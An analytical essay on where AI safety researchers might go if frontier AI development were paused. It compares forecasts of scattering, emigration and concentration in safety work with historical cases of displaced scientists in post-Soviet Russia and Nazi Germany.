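# The outside options of AI safety researchers in a pause, compared with those of displaced scientists of the past

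## Outside options, alignment researchers and the kinds of pause

In labour economics, a worker's outside option is the best alternative to their present job. When a government or funder cuts off a line of research, the scientists working on it may go into industry, emigrate, change subject or stay where they are, and their choice depends heavily on their outside options.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which governments would halt part of the research on artificial intelligence. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California that argues for such a halt. The paper cites a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans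 at every cognitive task, until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely. A pause is a halt or deliberate slowing of the development of more capable frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. It would interrupt the work of both the people who build those systems and the people who are trying to make them safe.

One example of the latter is an alignment researcher at a frontier lab in San Francisco. An alignment researcher works mainly on making AI systems reliably act as intended, and a frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general models. This researcher tests each new model for deceptive behaviour and looks for training methods that reduce it. If the company stopped training new models, the researcher would still have a desk, a salary and a team, and could still study last year's model, but would have no new ones to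 test. They could stay, or try a rival lab, a nonprofit, a university, an ordinary software company or a job abroad.

### The rule for leaving

Let S be the value to a researcher of staying, A the value of an alternative, and c the value lost in moving to it. The researcher leaves if A − c is greater than S for at least one alternative, and goes wherever A − c is largest. Value includes pay, how interesting the work is, where it is, and whether the researcher can do it with a clear conscience. The losses from moving might include time and money spent on a new visa, forfeited shares, or a year spent learning another field.

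The rule is almost a truism, but it shows that a pause can make researchers' present jobs worse without pushing them out. Suppose that before the pause staying is worth 100 to a researcher, in an invented unit that combines money with everything else. The best alternative is worth 95, but moving would subtract 10, leaving 85, so the researcher stays. The pause then reduces the value of staying to 80. If the alternative has kept its value, the researcher leaves, because 85 is more than 80. But if the alternative was a similar post at a rival lab that has also paused, it may now be worth only 75. Moving would then yield 65, so the researcher stays, though worse off than before.

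A pause can therefore change the appeal of both staying and leaving at once, and it is hard to predict in which direction. When the lab Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October 2026, for example, its stock had never traded on a public market, and the offering price was still blank. A pause that began at such a point could lower the value employees expected their shares to have, giving them less reason to stay. It could also delay when they could sell. If leaving early meant giving up shares, the delay would raise the cost of leaving and keep people in their jobs.

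The work might get duller without new models to examine, or it might get better if the company redirected idle computing power and management attention to alignment.

It is even harder to predict whether conscience would lead researchers to stay or leave during a pause. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher with that view may be more comfortable working for a lab once it has stopped. Another may have joined only because they thought someone careful should be there while the company was racing, and may now feel free to go. We can't infer much from a respondent's support for a pause about whether they would stay or leave.

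A pause also changes a researcher's outside options because other researchers are considering leaving at the same time. One researcher who resigns in an ordinary month has little effect on the job market. If several hundred people with similar skills start looking in the same week, each opening attracts more applicants, and each applicant is less likely to get it. Funders and governments could counteract this by creating jobs.

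### How many people

The safety workforce, which includes alignment researchers and people who evaluate, monitor, secure or govern advanced AI, is small. *Safety Research & Resources*, a reference page on the field, gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety work across 68 active organisations in 2025, and about 500 in governance and policy. A comparable estimate for 2022 was 300 and 100, so the total nearly tripled in three years.

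These figures date from September 2025 and rest on one person's rough count. The compiler searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, looked at each one's website, staff profiles and published work, and then guessed how many people there worked on safety. The guesses for the big labs were low, with 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. One reader thought that DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. The compiler agreed that many lab employees do safety work part of the time and that counting recognisable teams leaves them out. Another reader noticed that each update had raised the figures for past years as well as the present one, and inferred that the technical count was probably still too low by 50 to 100 per cent, which would put the true number between 900 and 1,200.

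Other errors inflated the count, such as an organisation listed twice and a broad academic centre credited with 25 people when perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The undercount still looks like the bigger problem, and it is worst at the frontier labs, which a pause would affect first.

A newer count, from Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, covers only those labs. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of the safety staff were at OpenAI, while reports put xAI's team at two or three.

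That is more than four times the 85 technical staff whom the 2025 list placed at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Hiring may account for part of the gap, but definitions probably account for more. As Mentat points out, Olson left "safety role" undefined, and the label can cover alignment research, attacks on a model to find its faults, policy work, and the moderation of ordinary abuse. Outside options differ widely across these jobs, since a content-moderation specialist can go to any large internet company, while someone who studies deception in frontier models has fewer places to continue that work. A few hundred is a fair guess for the number of alignment researchers proper at the four labs, and nobody has published a better estimate.

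The share may also have changed since. Days after Olson's column, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI meant to nearly double its staff by the end of 2026. The field is also larger on the widest definition, which includes researchers inside labs and universities. On that definition, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on major AI risks at "several thousand", according to *Safety Research & Resources*.

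Scher and colleagues estimated how many people work on frontier AI in general, because a treaty that restricts research has to keep track of researchers. They added up the contributors named in the technical reports or announcements of six leading models, from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 down to 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2, and got 2,708. Some labs, including Anthropic and xAI, don't publish such lists, so they raised the estimate to about 5,000 technical staff at top AI companies. They think a much smaller group, likely in the hundreds, is critical to progress. They base this partly on an interview with David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

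Attendance at top AI conferences, about 70,000, gives a looser upper figure. Scher later put the population relevant to the frontier at "thousands or tens of thousands" in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Contributor lists are a crude measure because they can include people who helped for a week and omit people who left before publication, so only the order of magnitude deserves much trust.

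The labour market beyond the frontier is far larger. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, a June 2026 data brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States design, train, adapt or deploy AI systems for a living, and counts 331,445 advertisements for such jobs in 2025. That is about 300 advertisements for each member of the worldwide safety workforce, as counted in 2025. An alignment researcher who just wanted a technical job in AI would therefore have many to apply for, at least as long as a pause did not restrict ordinary AI business.

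The ratio between the two frontier groups matters more for anyone who wants to stay in safety. If a tenth of the 5,000 technical staff at the top companies lost their jobs in a pause, those 500 people would outnumber all the safety employees Olson found at the four labs, and some would apply for safety jobs. An alignment researcher's prospects therefore depend partly on what happens to colleagues in capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable.

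### Four kinds of pause

"Pause" covers several quite different events, and they do different things to jobs.

In a one-company pause, a single lab stops training more capable models while its rivals carry on. The researcher in San Francisco then has the best outside options of any case considered here, because the rivals want the same skills, offer similar pay and may be a short walk away. The lab also stays in business, with existing models to sell. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that over about a year sales and related roles rose from 17 to 31 per cent of open positions at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI. Much of the increase was in technical jobs that help clients use AI. These are shares of vacancies, and the shares of existing staff could differ. Still, they suggest that a growing part of a lab's business would survive a halt in training, and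 revenue from that part can fund the wages of staff who do other work.

A pause in one country removes all of its frontier labs as alternative employers at once. A researcher there could still do safety or other work at home, or take a frontier job in a country that has not paused. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If that is roughly right, labs doing comparable work would exist abroad almost from the start, though they might not hire the researcher, and the researcher might not want to go.

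When many countries jointly stop training frontier models, researchers who want to work on new ones have little reason to emigrate. Much other research can continue, because a limit on training restricts computing power, and AI also improves through better algorithms and data. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by a MIRI colleague, Peter Barnett, of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them had taken less computing capacity to develop than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, a tiny amount for a frontier lab. Under a limit on training alone, labs would therefore have reason to keep many of their researchers, and perhaps to compete harder for those who can get more out of small experiments. This may be the mildest of the large pauses for alignment researchers, because their teams stay together, existing models remain available, and rival labs still have research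 departments to move to.

MIRI's proposal goes further, because its authors think that progress in algorithms would eventually make a limit on computing power ineffective. Under it, many countries would stop large training runs and ban or monitor some research. Scher guesses informally that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level once it became illegal, but calls the figure speculative. If headcount fell in step with effort, between 4,500 and 4,950 of the 5,000 technical staff at top companies would need other work. Some could keep existing models running, since the labs could still serve those to customers. The rest would be looking for jobs at the same time, in every participating country, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that experts "may find themselves unemployed". Of the four kinds of pause, this is the one in which alignment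 researchers would face the most competition for whatever safety posts existed, and the only one in which the law might apply to their own projects.

### Losing a job, losing funding, losing permission

A researcher can lose three separate things, each with a different remedy, though people tend to describe all of these events as researchers "losing their work".

Someone who loses a job still has the skills and the legal right to use them. Staying is no longer possible, so under the rule the researcher takes the best alternative, even a poor one. A new employer can solve the problem, and may do so within weeks if the researcher was in demand. A one-company pause that ended in layoffs would put researchers in this position.

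A loss of funding affects a project or an organisation before it affects individual researchers. A nonprofit whose donors withdraw, or a university group whose grant runs out, may keep its staff for some months, and the work remains legal. Another funder can replace the lost money, or the researchers can continue some of the work in their spare time or at a new employer, though experiments that need expensive computing power are hard to continue that way. A government might well cut funding before it tries any other measure. Scher and colleagues suggest that domestic efforts to restrict research could begin with funding and publication, because most researchers want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens".

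Permission is different because no employer or donor under the same law can give it back. Restricted research is research that an agreement bans or places under monitoring. A researcher whose project becomes restricted gains nothing by moving to a rival employer under the same law. If the project is banned, the researcher can only change subject, move to a country outside the agreement, or break the law, and Scher thinks penalties could plausibly include prison. If the rule only requires monitoring, the researcher may be able to continue with an inspector's approval.

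A researcher can suffer one of the three losses without the others. The researcher in San Francisco might keep a well-paid job at a lab that earns its income from existing models, but not be allowed to run the experiments they joined to do. Unemployment figures would not count this person. A nonprofit researcher might have full permission to continue but no funding.

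## Three forecasts of where safety researchers would go

People who argue about an AI pause mostly argue over whether it would be wise. They mention where the researchers would go only in passing, usually to support another point, so their forecasts have to be pieced together. Safety researchers might scatter into other work, move to countries that have not paused (where labs may keep developing frontier AI), or concentrate in funded safety jobs.

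No large pause has yet tested the forecasts. OpenAI paused some of its work after security incidents in the summer of 2026, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the labs had settled on the milder word "pacing". At the end of November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to a training run but continued its research. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. A pause that small hardly changes anyone's outside options.

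### Scattering into other work

The argument that safety researchers would scatter starts from the claim that a pause would harm their research. In a 2023 online debate, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that alignment work depends on quick feedback. Researchers try a method on a model, see where the model misbehaves, correct the method and try again. She said a pause would break this loop by confining researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

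Belrose's evidence was the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, which she treated as an accidental pause. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy on an internet forum and occasionally ran toy experiments. She wrote that MIRI, which led the theoretical work, had since admitted failure, and that most people now saw the research programme that the computer scientist Stuart Russell began in 2016 as irrelevant to modern AI. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which progress stalls and plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment can refute them. Researchers might also have to seek government approval for safety projects that could make models more capable, which would slow them further.

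All of this concerns the quality of the research. Nobody has argued in full that the researchers would then leave, so the remaining steps are a reconstruction. Once researchers stop learning much from experiments, they find the work duller and have fewer results to show a funder. Those with the best outside options leave first, which makes the team a worse place to work and leads a few more to leave. Over a year or two, people move, mostly one at a time, to ordinary software companies, finance or university teaching.

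Belrose's own history of the field gives some reason to doubt this outcome. By her account, the alignment community did poor work before GPT-3, but it kept working. A field can retain its members through a bad decade if they joined because they cared about its question. Today's researchers may be less patient, since many have only worked by running experiments on large models.

Her premise is also dated. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight and thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the researcher in San Francisco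 would have plenty to do with last year's model. But Amodei is defending pacing, under which labs keep training new models more slowly. He does not claim that existing models would provide enough to study through a ten-year halt.

*Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, a forum post about what a responsible frontier lab would look like, tentatively suggests that models at the level of GPT-4 could teach researchers most of what they want to know about how training shapes behaviour, at a cost of tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A commenter was less sure, and supposed for illustration that a safety finding has a 25 per cent chance of failing to carry over to each new generation of models. A method developed today would then have a 42 per cent chance of still working three generations later. This would make present work less valuable to a researcher who cares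 mainly about the models that labs will build after the pause.

The same commenter expected a pause to be "much more chaotic" than others in the discussion assumed, and by default too fragile to last several years. The commenter thought a company that wanted to sustain a long pause might have to be willing to fire three-quarters of its staff and earn its income by running openly available models for customers. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a post from August 2026, gives a similar view from antra, a pseudonymous contributor to the group Anima Labs. Antra calls doing the science during a pause a "pipe dream", and doubts that governments could regulate the training of new AI systems for more than three or four years before somebody defected.

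A chaotic pause may bring layoffs, but a short one gives researchers who still have jobs a reason to wait. Suppose another job would be better for a researcher by 15 units a year for as long as the pause lasts, but moving to it would mean a one-time loss of 30 units. The researcher then expects to gain by leaving only if they expect the pause to last more than two years. If everybody expected the pause to collapse within months, many researchers would stay in their jobs, even if they were bored.

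The scatter forecast depends on researchers running out of things to learn from existing models fairly soon, and on either layoffs or a widespread belief that the pause will be long. It also depends on safety employers not hiring the researchers who lose or leave their jobs.

### Moving abroad

Belrose doubted that every country able to build powerful AI would join a pause, since each could gain a great deal by refusing, or by signing and then cheating. If only some Western countries paused, she expected illegal labs to spring up inside them and use computers in non-pausing countries to escape detection. She also expected governments outside the pause to encourage investment in AI while they had the chance. Researchers would join a "brain drain" to labs there, and might not have to leave home because they could work remotely.

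Belrose, though, expected to lose "the least safety-conscious AI researchers", which suggests that alignment researchers would be among the last to follow. The forecast could be extended to them, though this is again a reconstruction. If the frontier moves abroad, much of the danger moves with it, so a researcher who joined a lab because someone careful should be there has the same reason to follow. Belrose also calls alignment and capabilities "almost inseparable", since the methods that make a model better behaved also tend to make it more useful. If she is right, even a foreign lab with little interest in safety would pay for alignment researchers' skills.

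*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post, makes the fullest argument about what staff would do in a pause. It considers a pause by a single company. The people who build that company's frontier models have inside knowledge that its rivals want, and they also have leverage. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse, and the post suggests that an overnight pause could provoke a backlash on a similar scale. Labs that paused would lose staff to labs that did not, and this prospect would discourage any lab from pausing.

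This resembles Belrose's brain drain, with companies in place of countries, but the comparison is loose because changing employers within San Francisco is much easier than emigrating. The author admits to knowing "approximately nothing" about how the labs govern themselves and, like Belrose, is writing about capabilities staff.

One commenter on the post thought governments would react to very powerful AI by nationalising the labs and banning AI researchers from emigrating. The commenter expected those governments to race ahead with military uses rather than pause. But a government that was serious about a pause might also stop researchers from leaving, and then the forecast that they would emigrate would be wrong even if they wanted to go.

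Some capabilities research might go underground without anyone crossing a border. Antra says that there is already a "huge" amount of untracked computing power, that capabilities research needs less of it than people assume, and that any real threat of regulation would scatter it into grey and black markets. Many alignment researchers seem unlikely to follow that research underground. As Belrose pointed out, illegal labs would presumably care much less about safety than legal ones, and people who took up alignment work for reasons of conscience are unlikely to join them.

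In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes Anthropic and others can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His worry about authoritarian states is about which governments end up with the most powerful systems. China could overtake a paused United States using the engineers it already has, even if no American researcher moved, and hundreds of researchers could leave for a friendly democracy without helping China. Amodei's view supports the premise that some labs abroad would carry on, but it is not evidence about who would work in them, so he should not be counted among those who expect researchers to leave.

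Amodei also doesn't think that any slowdown hands China the lead. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his view that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, thinks this is too optimistic. In Lifland's view, getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead is much shorter than that. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume work as slowly as they could without losing the race.

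Under this plan, researchers would have much reason to emigrate for only a limited period. A successful deal would slow the Chinese labs too, and a failed one would bring frontier jobs back to the United States. The forecast that researchers would move abroad fits best with the kind of pause that Belrose considered likely and Lifland wants to avoid, in which some countries stop for years while capable rivals continue.

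### Concentrating in safety work

The argument for concentration comes from the same comments on *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*. One participant predicted that a pause lasting several years would lead an "enormous number of people" to try to make AI systems safer, partly to unlock their economic value. The reasoning seems to be that companies could profit from developing the technology further only after showing it was safe, so money would shift from building more capable models to safety research, and researchers would move to where the funding was. The participant also expected many organisations outside the labs to get access to current frontier models, so that people could do safety work in more places than now.

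The commenter who expected chaos asked how anyone could distribute the latest models in a way that allowed safety research but not capabilities research, and how people would profit from safer systems during a pause. The second question poses a problem for the forecast, because investors who don't know when a pause will end can't predict when safety research will become profitable, and they may invest elsewhere. In that case, governments and charitable funders would have to pay for most of the new safety jobs.

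This commenter did want concentration, and proposed standards for it. During a pause, a lab should be able to spend more than half its computing power on safety and move more than half its capabilities researchers to meaningful safety projects. Those researchers should not continue capabilities research that stops just short of training a frontier model, or leave for a start-up that does such research. The lab should also raise safety to more than 10 per cent of its effort before the pause, because a jump from 2 to 50 per cent would be chaotic and waste a lot of work.

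These numbers imply that many people would move. Scher and colleagues estimated that the top companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff. If half of them do capabilities research, and half of those moved to safety research, it would gain 1,250 people, more than three times the number of safety staff Olson counted at four labs.

The post's author doubted that world-class researchers who took the job because of the stakes would retire when a six-month pause began, and expected many to turn willingly to the safety problem. They would have the talent, the expertise and a few months' head start with the most capable models. Another participant thought a frontier lab was a bad place for this work, because its people would be used to scaling up models and could become rich and powerful by resuming. This participant thought many should leave for organisations better suited to the work, possibly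 keeping their "trust and social ties". Both expected people to keep working on AI safety, but disagreed about who should employ them.

Other work that remained legal during a pause would compete for the same people. Another commenter noted that a pause on general AI need not stop narrower systems, such as those that predict protein shapes or drive cars. A lab could move its idle researchers to this work and earn money from it.

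The exchange is mostly about what a good lab should do. The post's hypothetical lab tells each new employee that it plans to pause one day and that the value of their shares "might tank" when it does. People who join on those terms are more likely to stay through a pause than people who never heard of the plan. One reader guessed that the existing labs would fail every item on the author's list, though Anthropic could argue for partial credit on a few.

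A lab could still prepare for such a switch. In the discussion of *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, one participant suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project they would join if the company stopped. Another thought the change would be less drastic than it sounds, because software companies reorganise all the time. The people who run the servers or clean the data could carry on much as before, and only the relatively few researchers would need new projects. It seems right that a company could reassign its staff this way, but reassignment would not necessarily make them want to stay.

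A government plan could push researchers towards safety more strongly. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One reader understood the plan to mean that governments should slow AI only as far as this lets alignment research outpace general AI research. The scenario also includes substantial efforts to slow algorithmic progress. If governments did this for ten years, a young researcher choosing a speciality would have good reason to pick alignment. But the AI Futures Project calls the plan a recommendation and explicitly not a prediction, so it is much stronger evidence of what a well-designed pause could do for the safety workforce than of what a real one would do.

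Where researchers would go depends heavily on the design of the pause, and Plan A's critics favor different designs. One critic would ideally dissolve the labs and make it illegal to pay AI researchers or train new ones, which would force OpenAI's employees to find something other than AI research to do. Others prefer a version of the AI Futures Project's stricter "Plan S" that aims for a halt of more than 25 years, which is most of a career. Researchers who expected a halt that long could not treat safety work as something to do until frontier research resumed.

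There is some evidence that lab employees would welcome a slowdown. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jan Leike. The labs appear to employ far fewer safety staff than that, so many signatories must work outside safety. They would be the most valuable recruits for an expanding safety field.

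However, the signatories asked for less than a pause. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, because society "may need the option to buy time". They did not promise to change jobs. Signing a statement is also far easier than giving up a project, and one signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

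*Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race* is a more demanding proposal from May 2026, in which researchers at the labs would jointly "walk away" from capabilities work. They could take a holiday, a sabbatical or unpaid leave, walk out, or turn up and refuse to do anything except safety projects. Even if the walkout succeeded, some researchers could therefore join safety teams while others went home.

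The concentration forecast also assumes that safety research will need many more humans. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow" and gives this as a reason to have AI systems do the work. The commenter who wanted labs to move half their capabilities staff also expected AI systems to do most of the research, unless the pause came soon. If AI systems did most of it, the computing power used for safety could grow much more than the number of jobs.

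### Where the forecasts part

The three forecasts disagree on five points:

- Scatter is more likely if other industries offer alignment researchers good pay for portable skills, meaning skills that keep most of their value with another employer or in another field.
- Concentration is more likely if team ties lead colleagues to stay or move together, and scatter if they leave one by one.
- Alignment researchers can stay in their field only if the law still allows their experiments and the models they may use still have something to teach them.
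- A move abroad requires labs in non-pausing countries that would hire alignment researchers, and alignment researchers who would accept.
- Concentration requires safety funders and employers with enough absorptive capacity, meaning the money, supervisors and computing power to make good use of many more people.

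## What decided where displaced scientists went in earlier cases

Governments have cut off scientists' work before, and economists have traced thousands of those scientists through archives, surveys and publication records. No earlier group closely matches alignment researchers. But some of the cases show how a small grant, a former colleague abroad or a partial ban affected people's choices, which is firmer evidence than forecasts about AI.

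### The Soviet collapse and the price of staying

In 1988 the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had about 27 per cent of the world's scientists and engineers, slightly more than North America. The Soviet state collapsed three years later, and so did its funding for science. The economist Ina Ganguli calculated from a household survey in *Saving Soviet Science* (2011) that the average Russian wage in 1993 was about $26 a month. Some scientists received $7 a month, and others went unpaid for long periods.

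The collapse also opened the borders and created a private sector. In terms of the rule for leaving, staying became less valuable, the alternatives became more valuable, and people who had rarely been allowed to travel could now move. Dezhina and Graham (2002), who reviewed the first ten years of Western support for Russian research, reported that many leading scientists took top positions in the United States and Europe, while thousands of others gave up science. In *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Ganguli compared emigrants with stayers among more than 15,000 Russian scientists who had published in the top Soviet journals, and found that the emigrants were younger, more often men, and more productive. FREE Policy Briefs (2014) used the addresses on scientists' papers to show that arrivals in the United States jumped in the early 1990s and continued for several years.

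Some Soviet scientists emigrated and others scattered, and their publication records strongly affected which they did. Foreign universities could judge physicists by their published papers, so those with few papers had to look for work at home, and often found it outside physics.

Money also affected how many people left. In December 1992 the financier George Soros pledged $100 million to support scientists in the former Soviet Union. The next year his foundation gave more than 26,000 of them $500 each, roughly a year's salary. To move quickly, it gave the money to anyone who applied, had published three papers in listed journals since 1988 and met a few other conditions.

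The test allowed Ganguli to compare nearly identical people. For example, two Moscow physicists of about the same age might both have published two papers in 1992. If one had published a third paper in 1988 and the other in 1987, only the first would have qualified. That one year is unlikely to reflect any important difference in talent or prospects, so if many such pairs later diverged, the grant is probably the reason.

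Half of the scientists who just missed the cutoff published something between 1998 and 2002. Ganguli estimated that receiving the grant raised this share by 40 percentage points. That is a very large effect for $500, and it deserves some suspicion. Many eligible scientists never applied, so reaching the cutoff raised the probability of having a grant by only about 15 points. A 40-point effect on recipients therefore corresponds to a gap of about six points between the two groups as a whole, which Ganguli had to scale up. When Ganguli looked only at people within a year of the cutoff and compared them by eligibility instead of receipt, few of the results on staying or emigrating were statistically significant, though there was an effect on staying outside Moscow. The estimates also concern scientists with modest publication records, and they define "staying in science" as publishing at least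 one paper, so someone who kept a laboratory job but published nothing counts as having left.

The difference between Moscow and everywhere else is more useful for thinking about AI. In Moscow, the grant had no detectable effect on whether scientists stayed in science. Ganguli explains that Moscow offered better-paid work outside science and more sources of research money, so $500 mattered less. But among Moscow scientists who went on publishing, the grant reduced emigration by 32 points. It had no such effect elsewhere, perhaps because the embassies and the main international airport were in Moscow and few scientists in the provinces could realistically have gone abroad anyway.

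Emigration fell, although in theory the $500 could have raised it, since a scientist could spend the money on a visa and a plane ticket instead of staying and living on it for a year. A second grant gave $1,000 to the research teams of applicants who had published in the most cited journals. It seems to have helped team leaders emigrate, probably by keeping up the research that made them attractive to foreign employers.

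Surprisingly, one payment in 1993 still mattered five to nine years later. Ganguli suggests that it helped people get through the worst of the crisis, kept them in touch with other researchers, or led them to expect more funding. The published version, Ganguli (2017), reports over 28,000 grantees and also concludes that the grants kept scientists in science and had lasting effects.

An alignment researcher in San Francisco is much more like the Moscow physicist than the provincial one, because other employers are close by and pay well. A small emergency grant probably wouldn't keep them in the field. It might do more for a researcher at a nonprofit in a city with few technology companies, or for a doctoral student.

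### Paying weapons scientists not to leave

Western governments worried most about scientists who could build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In the early 1990s the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which paid these scientists to do civilian research. By March 1996 it was paying part of the salaries of about 12,500 scientists and engineers, according to the National Research Council's *The ISTC After Two Years* (1996). On average the grants covered half a researcher's time.

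American government auditors pointed out that recipients could spend the other half on weapons, since most of them still worked at weapons institutes. The centre's officials answered that they had never meant to stop all weapons work, only to give people another way to earn a living. A National Research Council committee visited 13 institutes, met about 100 scientists, and concluded that they now earned enough to stay and were less likely to emigrate. This is a reasonable judgement, but the committee had no comparable group without grants. An unknown number of the 12,500 recipients would have stayed without the money.

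The centre was less successful at moving weapons scientists into commercial work. The committee thought the typical scientist knew nothing about how a company in a market chooses a problem or sells a result. Alignment researchers at frontier labs already work for companies, so they would find this move much easier.

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reported a survey on the risk that Russian scientists would build bombs for a dictator. About a fifth said they would consider working in a rogue state. According to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture Ball gave in 2004, the survey covered over 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. Of the grant recipients, 12 per cent said they were willing to move to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work, against 25 per cent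 of those who had never received a grant.

Ball concluded that the assistance programmes worked. The figures are consistent with that but don't establish it, because the grants weren't awarded at random. Scientists who won Western grants may have been more productive, had more friends in the West or liked the West more than those who never applied, who made up most of the comparison group. Any of these differences could have made a job in North Korea less appealing. The figures are also approximate, since two halves at 12 and 25 per cent average 18.5 per cent, a little below the 21 per cent Ball gave for the whole sample.

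A bigger problem is that people who say they "would consider" moving may not move. Respondents answered without having an offer, persuading their families or obtaining a visa, and the survey did not follow up with them. It also missed scientists who had already emigrated, because they were no longer at the institutes, and those at sites run by Russia's atomic energy ministry, which refused access. Those sites employed many of the people who worried Western governments most.

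Still, scientists in and around Moscow were less willing to go than others in the survey, as one would expect if they had better alternatives at home. Those who had done weapons research were as willing as the rest. Most respondents favoured controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad, so some scientists would apparently accept limits on their own outside options for the sake of security.

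In a 2012 paper, the labour economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied the effects of Soviet mathematicians who arrived in the United States after 1992. They found that American mathematicians whose specialities overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive, and more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The number of good university posts had not grown to match the number of good mathematicians. The departures also damaged the careers of Russian doctoral students who remained, according to later work by Borjas and Doran, and by Ganguli, cited in *War and Science in Ukraine* (Ganguli and Waldinger, 2023).

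Capabilities researchers who moved into safety work during a pause could displace alignment researchers in the same way, unless the number of jobs grew. The field could gain talent while its current members left for other work.

### Dismissed academics in Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a civil service law that it used to expel academics of Jewish origin from German universities. By 1939 nearly all of them had lost their positions. This case is the best evidence on how colleagues affect who gets out and where they go. It can't help us judge how scientists weigh a dull job against a better-paid one, because staying in Germany ruined these academics' careers and later endangered their lives.

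In *Persecution and Escape*, Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of 1,370 dismissed academics from every discipline and traced 1,327 of them through sources including shipping lists, naturalisation records and obituaries. By January 1939, 74 per cent had emigrated, compared with 31 per cent of Germany's Jewish population as a whole. By January 1945, the figures were 81 and 51 per cent. About 470 of the academics were in the United States by 1945 and about 250 were in Britain.

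An émigré could help others find posts, as the mathematician Richard Courant did. He left Göttingen in 1933, spent a year at Cambridge and then moved to New York University. He recommended his former colleague Fritz John for a temporary post at Cambridge, later helped him get a permanent one at the University of Kentucky, and eventually brought him to New York. Dozens of other mathematicians wrote to Courant for help.

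Becker and colleagues measured this kind of help by counting how many people who had worked in each academic's subject and city between 1929 and 1933 had emigrated by the start of 1935. Ten more such colleagues made an academic five percentage points more likely to emigrate by 1939. The average academic had eleven such colleagues.

Well-connected academics might have been more employable for other reasons, so Becker et al. also made an estimate using only differences in how many of a person's colleagues lost their jobs early. These differences arose because the 1933 law exempted some Jewish academics, and the government revoked the exemptions only after the Nuremberg racial laws of September 1935. They had little to do with the person's own abilities, and the resulting estimate was very similar.

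Of 58 mathematicians with at least one early émigré among their colleagues, 83 per cent had emigrated by 1945, against half of the ten with none. This 33-point gap is weak evidence of how much connections mattered, because the group of ten is very small and its members may have differed in other ways. The estimate of five points for ten colleagues is more credible, and it is modest beside the overall emigration rate of 74 per cent.

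Early émigrés in the United States or Britain made their former colleagues more likely to go to those two countries and less likely to go anywhere else. The effect was about twice as strong if they had worked together recently, and ties within a department seem to have mattered more than ties to other departments in the same city.

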